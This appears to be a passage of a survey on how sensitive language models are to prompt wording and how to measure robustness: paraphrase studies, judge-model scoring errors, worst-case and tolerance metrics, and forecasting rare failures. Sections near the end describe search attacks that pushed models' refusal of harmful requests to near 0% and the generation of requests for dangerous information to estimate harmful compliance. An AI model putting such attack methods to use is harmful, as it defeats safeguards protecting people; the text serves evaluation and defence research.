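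Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a program that searches for prompts on which a model behaves inappropriately. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. A search over thousands of prompts will turn up some failures that depend on the exact wording or on one unlucky sample. To check for this, the researchers took the 45 prompts with the worst failures in each of nine experiments, wrote 20 variants of each prompt and sampled 100 responses to every variant, for a total of 90,000 responses per experiment.

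Rewording usually didn't eliminate the failures and lowered average failure rates only slightly. These rates were generally in the tens of percent, except in an experiment on misplaced mathematical reasoning. But the averages don't show how much the variants differed. A failure rate of 30% could mean that every variant fails 30% of the time or that 30% of the variants always fail.

Murray and colleagues also found changes in style that did have a large effect, and traced them to training data. Tülu 3, an open model, had learned from short data-extraction tasks with headings such as "Context:". When the researchers put logic questions into this style, Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens, often giving a single word instead of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2 7B, the comparison model, changed little. A set of ordinary paraphrases could easily miss such an effect if none of them used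 that style.

### When the scorer causes the gap

Repeated runs can't reveal a scorer that makes the same mistake every time. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such mistakes explain much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They used greedy decoding for all the models, so sampling noise should have had little effect.

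The researchers scored the same tests in two ways. One used the fixed rules common in earlier work. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the rule took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the rule counted words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the reference was "50 years". For MATH, the rule extracted the final answer and used algebra software to check whether that answer was equivalent to the reference.

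The other method gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's written response, and used it to judge whether the response matched the reference. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no fixed scoring rule, so only the judge scored it.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the fixed rule, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points with the judge, but twelve scores with such a small standard deviation can't span more than about 2.5 points.)

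An accuracy of 25% matches random guessing among four options. This probably happened because some templates asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". When a model is about to write "I", the probabilities it gives the letters A to D may be a poor indication of its answer.

The judge also made the ranking of the models more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same models under both methods.

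| Benchmark | Models | Fixed rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | – | 0.81 |

The MATH result shows that a fixed rule can work as well as a judge if it recognises equivalent answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking of the four models was still unstable with the judge, perhaps only because their scores were so similar that small changes could reorder them.

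Older models showed the same pattern. The standard deviation for Llama 2 7B fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge replaced the fixed rule, so the improvement isn't due to newer models being more robust.

### Answers that still changed

Hua and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of three students. For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions in all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was weakest on NarrativeQA, where kappa was 0.67 and the students also disagreed most among themselves.

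According to the students, the models got 73% of the questions either right in all 12 templates or wrong in all 12. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates matter little. But the models got the other 27% right in some templates and wrong in others, so the per-question best and worst scores differ by 27 points. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was 48 points. Neither fixed rules nor high-temperature sampling can explain these gaps, although scoring errors may account for part of them.

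The standard deviations can be small even when many individual answers change. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of Gemma 2's sampled answers changed between right and wrong, but its overall score hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A developer can therefore largely ignore the differences between these 12 templates, but wording may still matter to a user with a single question.

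### Errors by the judge

A judge model can hide real differences between wordings. Suppose it accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. A template with true accuracy $a$ then gets a measured accuracy of

$$f+(t-f)\,a.$$

If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, a true difference of 20 points between two templates appears as 16.

The same errors can make per-question scores look less stable than they are, as faulty paraphrases do. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of right answers at random, a model that answers a question correctly in all 12 templates still has a 46% chance of a worst-case score of 0 on that question.

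Judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their own instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five judge models with five versions of each instruction, at a temperature close to zero. When the judges rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5 against a reference, the average kappa between versions was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for a Qwen model to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B. In a separate check with identical instructions, kappa was 0.89 near zero temperature but only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. So a judge that samples at an ordinary temperature may be unreliable even when its instructions stay the same.

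Rewording the judge's instruction could also change which model appeared best. On SQuAD v2, a test of reading comprehension, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third of four models, depending on the instruction's wording. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed.

These findings don't transfer directly to *Flaw or Artifact?*, whose judge only checked whether an answer matched the reference. A scale from 1 to 5 leaves more room for disagreement, such as whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5. Hua and colleagues also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got nearly the same results. But they didn't report results for reworded versions of the judge's instruction, so the effect of its wording on their scores is unknown.

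### When software reads the answer

A judge that considers only meaning will also accept answers in the wrong format. This is reasonable if a person will read the answers, but a program may need an exact format. Several of the multiple-choice templates specified one, such as "Your choice: B", but the judge's instructions were to consider only the final answer. The judge could therefore accept "It's the second one", while a program looking for an option letter would fail.

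The fixed rule for multiple-choice questions didn't test this either, since it compared the probabilities of the options and didn't use a written reply. Gemma 2's 25% therefore doesn't show that it failed to follow the requested format.

Evaluators who care about both the meaning and the format of a reply can score them separately. If a model gives the right answer 95% of the time but uses the required format only 80% of the time, a person could use 95% of its replies, while a program could use at most 80%.

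## What the measurements have found about language models

In 2024, Cao and colleagues found that rewording a request to a language model could turn an answer as good as GPT-4 Turbo's into a much worse one. They tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and six open models on RobustAlpacaEval, their benchmark of whole requests, each worded in eleven ways. Each score estimates the chance that a model's answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's, so 50% means the two are about equally good.

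| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 4.42 | 15.27 | 36.60 | 11.78 |
| ChatGPT | 5.44 | 19.96 | 39.88 | 12.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.22 | 21.82 | 45.26 | 14.60 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 | 13.32 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 | 16.25 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.73 | 31.04 | 62.38 | 19.07 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

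Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18%, but it scored 9.38% on the worst wording of each request and 54.86% on the best.

Larger models had higher averages but no smaller spread. From the 7B to the 70B version of Llama 2, the average rose by about 10 points and the standard deviation by about 2. Cao and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model doesn't make it more robust. But a model that nearly always loses has little room to vary. If the average is $a$, the standard deviation can be at most $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. As a share of this maximum, the spread was 34% for the 7B version, 38% for 13B and 34% for 70B, which suggests that sensitivity to wording stayed about the same. For Gemma, the share rose from 33% to 41%.

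The worst wording also differed between models. All three Llama models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. Picking each model's worst wording at random from the eleven would give 0.8% and 9%, so the models agreed only slightly more often than chance.

Cao and colleagues also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. They describe the value of 0.44 for the Llama family as moderate agreement. However, random rankings by $k$ models give an average W of $1/k$ rather than 0, which is already 0.33 for three models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models is easier to interpret:

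$$\bar\rho=\frac{kW-1}{k-1}.$$

This gives 0.16 for the Llama models, 0.10 for the Gemma models and 0.11 for all seven. A wording that works badly for one model may work well for another, even in the same family.

Cao and colleagues also couldn't reliably predict the worst wording from the model's hidden states or from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. A developer therefore can't give users a list of phrasings to avoid. Wahle found similar differences between models in their responses to reworded instructions. Changing the forms of words improved Command R+'s summaries by 23.6% but made those of Llama 3 8B, a smaller model, 16.4% worse.

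### Steadier answers on easier datasets

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it. If they are right, robustness would improve with accuracy, so researchers could spend less effort measuring it separately.

One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest dataset, IMDB, contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and the hardest, GPQA, contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings of the prompt, two numbers of solved examples, three levels of noise and two temperatures. One kind of noise replaced spaces with another character, such as a tab, and another added random strings at the beginning and end. A model counted as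 consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 pairs of model and dataset. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and answered 81% to 94% of the questions consistently.

The models' errors on IMDB must have been concentrated on a few questions. A model that is 97% accurate over 24 configurations could answer as many as 72% of the questions inconsistently if its errors all fell on different questions, but these models answered far fewer inconsistently.

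The 92.4% mostly reflects differences between datasets, because average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA. It is much weaker evidence that a more accurate model is more consistent on the same dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, at about 94%, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. That difference is too large to be explained by chance in which 100 questions were chosen. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this exception but consider differences between models modest compared with the overall trend.

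ToRR is a benchmark in which models answer questions about tables. Its robustness score is one minus the range of a model's marks on each example, averaged over examples. In a later re-analysis, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with performance across ToRR's ten datasets.

Within a single dataset, more accurate models are not always more robust. On FinQA, which asks for financial calculations, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, but the highest robustness score, 0.63. Its marks were steady because it failed almost every time. On an easier dataset, WikiTableQuestions, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2 72B performed almost equally well, at 0.85 and 0.86, but their robustness scores were 0.61 and 0.75.

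The ToRR results include closed models, all from 2024. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models in their own experiments because of the cost, and they advise caution in applying the findings to all models.

### A baseline that is easy to beat

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared the consistency they found with what high accuracy would produce by chance. Their baseline assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every question, equal to its overall accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy would then answer a given question correctly in all 24 configurations with probability $0.9^{24}$, or 8%. On IMDB, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, far below the models' actual consistency.

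However, real questions differ in difficulty. The table shows three hypothetical models that all have 90% accuracy on 100 yes/no questions.

| Model's behaviour | Same answer in all 24 configurations |
|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance of being right on every question | 8% |
| Is always right on the same 90 questions and always wrong on the other 10 | 100% |
| Knows the answers to 80 questions and flips a coin on the other 20 | 80% |

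Only the model in the top row fits the baseline's assumption. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a right answer to question $i$ in any one configuration. If the configurations are independent, the share of questions that a model gets right every time is expected to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{24}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{24}.$$

The right-hand side is the baseline. A model matches it if every question is equally hard and beats it otherwise. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some questions are easier than others, which is true of any benchmark.

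A stricter comparison is with a model that answers some questions correctly every time and guesses at random on the rest. On yes/no questions, such a model with 94% accuracy would always answer 88% of the questions correctly and guess on the other 12%, so it would be consistent on about 88%. The two gpt-oss models were consistent on only 78% and 56% of BoolQ questions, although both figures are far above the published baseline of about 23%. The models must sometimes have changed their answers to questions they usually got right.

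Some of these changes may have causes other than wording. The configurations included temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, so random sampling could change an answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared answers as strings, ignoring only differences in capitals and spacing, so a model that replied "yes" in 23 configurations and "The answer is yes" in the other would count as inconsistent. Hua and colleagues found similar scoring faults in other tests.

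Training experiments also suggest that accuracy and robustness can change separately. Sadrieh trained four models on several phrasings of each instruction. Different phrasings often pushed the same parameter in opposite directions, so he developed two training methods to resolve these conflicts. When he updated all the parameters, his methods nearly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Other training methods raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variance.

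### Eleven versions of 12,000 instructions

Performance and stability are also related within a single model. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, doing mathematics and telling stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each instruction in ten ways, Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score had a smaller standard deviation across their eleven versions, with an $R^2$ of 0.70.

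The paper calls this a scaling law, but it compares instructions for one model rather than models of different sizes. It therefore doesn't show that better models are less sensitive to wording.

A few bad answers can also produce this pattern. Replacing one of eleven scores of 95 with a 40 lowers the average to 90 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 16.

Many of the rewrites were not paraphrases. Two of the ten surrounded the instruction with irrelevant facts or fiction, and two made it vaguer with words such as "roughly" or "if applicable". A model given "roughly five examples" may reasonably produce six, but the judge compared the answers with the original instruction. The judge also scored all eleven answers together and was told to give different scores even for subtle differences, which spreads out the scores of answers that are almost equally good.

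The same paper describes an attempt to make prompts more stable by adding technical terms and explicit directions. The table shows the judge's scores before and after these additions, for 2,000 samples of each task.

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.17 | 83.22 | 12.96 | 7.73 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.50 | 80.32 | 14.15 | 9.53 |
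| Format conversion | 80.76 | 84.65 | 11.82 | 8.41 |
| Mathematics | 75.70 | 78.48 | 13.08 | 10.09 |
| Health and medicine | 83.49 | 81.47 | 8.71 | 4.33 |
| Creative writing | 78.85 | 72.55 | 9.13 | 4.28 |

The answers became more stable on every task, but they got worse in creative writing and medicine. The new prompts were also more specific. In one example, a request for a Python function to sort a list became a request for the QuickSort method. Much of the added stability may therefore come from leaving the model fewer choices. A developer may want that, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to paraphrase.

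### Small changes in medical questions

Sensitivity to wording could be dangerous in medicine, where patients and doctors often use different words for the same symptom. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3 (a medical version of Llama 3), and two models related to BERT on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. One test replaced medical terms with synonyms, and another changed the sentence structure.

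Response rates, the share of responses that counted as valid, fell slightly. GPT-3.5's fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with new sentence structures. Llama 3's fell from 99.4% to 96.2% and 94.8%, respectively. On 100 questions, a fall of three points is about three answers, which could easily be chance. The other measures, such as the similarity between an answer and the reference text, also fell by a few points.

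Alkaeed concludes that medical models are not inherently safe and that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful answers. In one example from the study, a changed prompt led to a wrong diagnosis, but the study's figures don't show how often this happens. An answer can closely resemble the reference text and still name the wrong drug, and Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity measures can miss such errors.

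Some of the replacements also changed the meaning. "Pyrexia" is a synonym for "fever", but another of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". The results are therefore weak evidence about sensitivity to paraphrase, even for the models tested, which are several generations old.

### Scientific agents and false premises

Stronger evidence about recent models comes from *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026). Lyu, Ma and colleagues turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps depend on earlier answers. Eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked through the original tasks and versions changed in one of 13 ways. The results are averages over three runs.

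A task counted as solved only if the final answer matched the reference solution and the reasoning was valid. Claude Opus 5 and human reviewers had to agree on this, without knowing which model had produced the work. The table shows the average loss in accuracy for eight of the changes. Average accuracy on the unchanged tasks was between 87% and 94%.

| Change | Does the task stay the same? | Loss in points |
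|---|---|---|
| Equivalent scientific term | Yes | 5.2 |
| Equivalent unit | Yes, but it may need a conversion | 5.5 |
| Different or reused symbol | Only if the meaning stays clear | 5.6 |
| Missing condition | No | 21.5 |
| False premise | No | 25.6 |
| Wrong citation | No | 11.2 |
| Corrupted data | No | 44.5 |
| Conflicting sources | No | 5.7 |

Only substituting equivalent terms or units clearly preserves a task's meaning. In one example, the task uses the equivalent term "nucleon number" instead of "mass number". The agent treats this as the number of neutrons and reports that a chlorine-37 atom has 37 neutrons instead of 20.

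False premises and corrupted data test whether a model notices bad information. This skill is important, but a model could lack it and still handle every paraphrase perfectly. Missing conditions are also a problem, because a model must give the original answer to be marked correct. If a task omits a measurement needed to date a piece of wood, a careful model might say that it can't calculate the age, and it would be marked wrong.

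The loss from equivalent terms is modest, but it is similar to the 6.4 points that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost to layout changes across Zhou and colleagues' 24 tasks. The tasks and changes differ too much for these results to rank the models, though the similarity is a reason not to assume that capable models are no longer sensitive to form.

Replacing a term with an equivalent one also lowered scores more late in a task (about 9.6 points) than early in it (about 3.4). Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because a model has fewer chances to correct a late mistake. Across all 13 kinds of change, when an error's effects spread beyond the step where it first appeared, they lasted until the end of the task 82.9% of the time. A misread word can therefore do more damage in a long task than in a single question.

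The models with the highest accuracy on the original tasks did not have the smallest drops. With equivalent terms, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 95.2% to 89.2%, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 81.7% to 81.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 started slightly lower, at 80.4%, and lost 5.0 points. With false premises, GPT-5.6 lost 31.1 points from 96.4%, while Claude Opus 5 lost 16.9 points from 89.1%.

These comparisons are evidence against a simple rule that better models are more robust. They don't contradict the finding that models are steadier on easier datasets, because all eight models were tested on the same tasks.

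### Whether sensitivity has fallen

A search in October 2026 found no report of worst-case, average-case and best-case accuracy over ordinary paraphrases for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The closest results come from Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen's AlienBench, which uses invented alien creatures. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average originality score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 out of 10, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Chance alone would produce a range of about 1.4 points, given ten runs per wording and the usual variation between runs. The wording therefore seems to affect both models' scores, but these scores don't measure correctness.

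Other recent tests measure agreement or choices instead of correctness. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Each of three rewordings of the system prompt changed 11% to 16% of the labels, though some of this may be sampling noise. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* rewrote 262 decision problems and found no statistically reliable change in how often four models made the choice under study.

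These two results are compatible, because a steady overall rate can hide changes in individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also found steady overall rates when it paraphrased TruthfulQA questions for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The share of correct answers changed by at most 2.6 points for any of them. GPT-3.5's rate was already about as steady as those of the newer models, so there was little room for improvement on this measure. Llama 2's overall rates were also steady in Hua and colleagues' tests once a judge model replaced the faulty scoring rule.

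The best evidence that individual answers have become more consistent comes from tasks that models have nearly mastered. On IMDB, several current open models usually judge a film review the same way in all 24 configurations. A change of wording is most likely to matter when a model is unsure, and models are unsure about few questions in such tasks. The evidence is much weaker for difficult questions and long tasks, where substituting equivalent terms still lowers recent models' scores by about five points on average.

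None of these studies separates the effect of a better model from that of an easier task. Cicek and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini the same questions but repeated identical prompts, so the newer model's steadier answers show less random variation, not less sensitivity to wording. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving old and new models the same paraphrases, running each paraphrase several times, and comparing the models on questions where their average success rates are similar. If the newer models' success rates still varied less between wordings, their robustness would have improved by more than their accuracy explains.

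## What average and best scores add to worst-case testing

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about medicines, each in 20 wordings, and scores 60% in the worst case, 92% on average and 97% in the best case. The worst-case score matters most if a single wrong dose is intolerable or some users will try to provoke one, because 40 of the questions have at least one wording that leads to a wrong answer. A company that wants to know how often its customers will get wrong answers needs the average. It can expect 8% of answers to be wrong if the wordings and their weights match what customers type.

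The best-case score helps the developer decide what to repair. The model gets only three questions wrong in all 20 wordings, and these account for 60 of its 160 wrong answers. The other 100 come from 37 questions that it usually gets right, so a better prompt or more varied training might remove those errors. The best-case score, found through elicitation, is also the one to use when testing whether a model has a dangerous ability at all.

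### One failure in 10,000

A model with a very high average score can still fail. If it fails on one use in 10,000 and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in 1,000 uses and 63% in 10,000. A million uses would produce about 100 failures on average. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably find no failures. Even after 10,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

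The calculation assumes that users' prompts are drawn at random from the distribution the evaluator tested. An attacker instead searches for a prompt that makes the model fail and can then send it repeatedly, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 offers little protection against attacks. Failure rates can also rise without an attacker. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that inputs that are very rare in training may become common after release.

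Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, give two reasons to study the worst case. If a model withstands every input in a stated set, no attack within that set can succeed, even one that nobody has invented yet. The worst case is also a property of the model, whereas an attack's success rate depends partly on the attacker's skill.

The argument against relying on worst-case testing is that the worst input may be one that nobody would send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search can find examples too rare to arise in practice. It can also miss failures that do arise if it covers the wrong kind of input. Rice and colleagues point out that the worst case has no useful meaning under unbounded Gaussian noise.

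A developer who fixes the worst failures first may spend time on strange strings while ordinary users keep running into a more common fault. That would be a poor use of time if the product had no hostile users and its errors were tolerable. But a developer can rarely be sure that nobody will send a particular input, and once someone publishes a successful attack, many people may copy it.

### Attacks that changed the right answer

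Even a correct worst-case argument needs a valid test, and many adversarial tests in NLP had serious flaws. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) re-examined five attack methods on 19 models. These methods edit a text until the model's prediction changes. Earlier studies had counted every such change as a successful attack if the original prediction was correct.

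Gupta and colleagues added two conditions for counting an attack as successful. The edit must leave the right answer unchanged, which they checked with GPT-4, and it must evade a separate detector that they trained to recognise edited texts. For GPT2-XL on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, the success rate of one attack fell from 94.9% to 6%.

That attack was a favourable case for the detector, which was trained on examples of the same method. With a character-editing method that the detector had not seen in training, the success rate fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and by 20.3 points on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic.

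The first condition removes invalid variants. On MNLI, three of the five methods changed the right answer about 40% of the time, and a fourth did so even more often. These rates are approximate, because Gupta and colleagues used 100 examples per task and estimate that GPT-4 was wrong in 10% to 20% of its judgements. The second condition removes edits that the detector catches, but those edits still make the model answer wrongly, and an attacker who knows about the detector may find a way around it.

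Chen and colleagues later measured how often three chat models refused 50 harmful requests when the attacker, a search program, had full access to the model and its defences. Four of the defences, including one that filters out improbable text, always treat the same prompt in the same way. For these four, the refusal rate fell to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence, and to 2% in the other. Real attackers usually have less access. The researchers also identified refusals by checking for refusal phrases, so a useless answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack.

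A weak search can make a fragile model look safe. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the search succeeded on 88% of requests, but on only 9.3% when a bug made the program split text into tokens differently in the search than in the final test. An evaluator who missed the bug would have concluded that the model withstood about nine in ten attacks.

In adversarial tests, invalid edits can therefore make models look worse than they are, and weak searches can make them look better. The drop from 94.9% to 6% also doesn't show that GPT2-XL understands language robustly. Gupta and colleagues took models that recognised duplicate questions with over 89% accuracy and tested them on simple skills, such as handling synonyms and negation. One model scored only 51%.

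### From the mean to the maximum

Rice and colleagues argue that most people want something between an average that hides rare failures and a maximum that depends on a single input. On the scale introduced earlier, with $\ell(v)\ge 0$ as the model's loss on variant $v$ and $D$ as the variant distribution, the score is

$$\lVert \ell\rVert_q=\left(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim D}\,[\ell(v)^q]\right)^{1/q}.$$

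A loss measures how wrong the model is, so lower scores are better. As before, $q=1$ gives the plain average.

Plain random sampling estimates this score badly for large $q$. Suppose the loss is 10 on one variant in 10,000 and 0.1 on all the others. At $q=100$ the true score is 9.1, but a sample of 500 variants has a 95% chance of missing the high-loss variant. If it does, the estimate is 0.1.

Rice and colleagues' estimator gradually shifts the sampling towards variants with high loss. It draws $m$ variants $v_1,\dots,v_m$, where the probability of drawing $v$ at step $i$ is proportional to

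$$\ell(v)^{t_i}\,D(v),$$

and $t_i$ rises evenly from 0 to $q$. The first draws come from the ordinary variant distribution, and later ones increasingly favour variants on which the model does badly. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\ell(v_i)\right)^{1/m}.$$

The geometric mean appears because the derivative of $\ln\mathbb{E}[\ell^t]$ with respect to $t$ is the average of $\ln\ell$ under the shifted sampling, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of $\ell$ under that sampling. Averaging this derivative from $t=0$ to $t=q$ gives $\frac{1}{q}\ln\mathbb{E}[\ell^q]$, the logarithm of the score.

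Rice and colleagues tried the estimator on image classifiers. The table shows the losses of three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when each pixel value may change by up to 3% of its range. The last column gives the largest loss that a search found.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
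| Images with random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Images altered by an attacker | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The classifier trained on attacked images has the highest average loss and by far the lowest maximum. At $q=10$, it does better than the ordinary classifier but worse than the one trained with noise. Reporting only the average and the maximum would hide how the ranking changes between them. For the ordinary classifier at $q=100$, naive sampling gave 1.153 instead of 2.718, because it mostly missed the large losses.

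The estimator doesn't work directly with answers marked right or wrong, because a right answer has a loss of 0 and a single 0 makes the whole product 0. For a language model, an evaluator could use a loss that is always positive, such as the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, but this requires access to the model's probabilities. Robey and colleagues also object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning. A product manager can't easily say whether customers need robustness at $q=10$ or $q=100$.

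### Tolerating a stated share of failures

Robey and colleagues propose a measure that is easier to interpret. The evaluator chooses a tolerance $\rho$, and a question counts as passed if the model answers at least a share $1-\rho$ of its variants correctly:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,P_{v\sim D_i}(\text{right answer})\ge 1-\rho\,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\rho=0.05$, the score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least 95% of wordings, with each wording weighted by its probability.

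The next table shows Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, in percent, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Their own training method is meant to make models robust to most changes rather than all.

| Training | Clean | Average under noise | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.05$ | $\rho=0.01$ | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Against attacks | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
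| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Their classifier labels 93.77% of the noisy copies correctly, and for 88.55% of the images it labels at least 99% of the copies correctly. This makes it clearly the best of the three for a camera exposed only to random noise. It would be useless against an attacker who can choose how to alter the images, which reduces its accuracy to 0.71%.

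The table also shows that training against the worst case lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. Robey and colleagues prove that such a loss need not occur if a few failures are tolerable. For two classes of normally distributed data and changes of limited size, the gap between the best achievable robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any tolerance above zero, but not if the classifier must withstand every change. Real images and texts are more complicated, so the proof gives only a reason to expect the same pattern there.

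For language models, a tolerance would also reduce the effect of faulty paraphrases. In the earlier example with ten paraphrases per question, these faults lowered a perfect model's worst-case score to about 60%. If the evaluator allows one wrong answer in ten, the same model scores 91%.

Testing a small tolerance requires many wordings of each question. Even if the model answers every sampled wording correctly, the evaluator needs 59 to be 95% confident that it fails on less than 5% of possible wordings, and 299 for less than 1%. With ten wordings per question, a tolerance of 5% allows no failures, so the measure is the worst case over those ten.

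A quantile also doesn't measure how bad the tolerated failures are. Two chatbots may both give acceptable answers to 95% of wordings. For the other 5%, one may give a vague answer while the other recommends a fatal dose. An evaluator can distinguish them by averaging the loss over the worst 5% of wordings, a measure called conditional value at risk in finance. Robey and colleagues use it in training because it is easier to minimise than the quantile.

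### Forecasting failures from a small sample

When failures are too rare to appear in a test, an evaluator can try to extrapolate from near misses. A model may refuse a harmful request in nearly every run and comply once in a million. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, $p(x)$, for each request $x$. The probability of at least one failure when the model answers $n$ requests once each is

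$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr).$$

If $n$ requests are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of at least one failure is $1-(1-\bar p)^n$, where $\bar p$ is the average failure rate. So the average determines the risk even for a catastrophic failure, as long as nobody searches for it. But a few unusual requests may account for most of $\bar p$, and a small test can easily miss them.

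Jones and colleagues found that the highest values of $p(x)$ grow in a regular way with the number of requests. They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. At the high end, the points lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 10 requests typically has a failure probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 100 typically has a failure probability of one in 10,000. The factor is then 2/3, and the forecast failure probability of the riskiest request is 0.2% among 1,000 requests, 1.7% among 10,000 and 6.5% among 100,000.

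To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of one specific harmful answer among up to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

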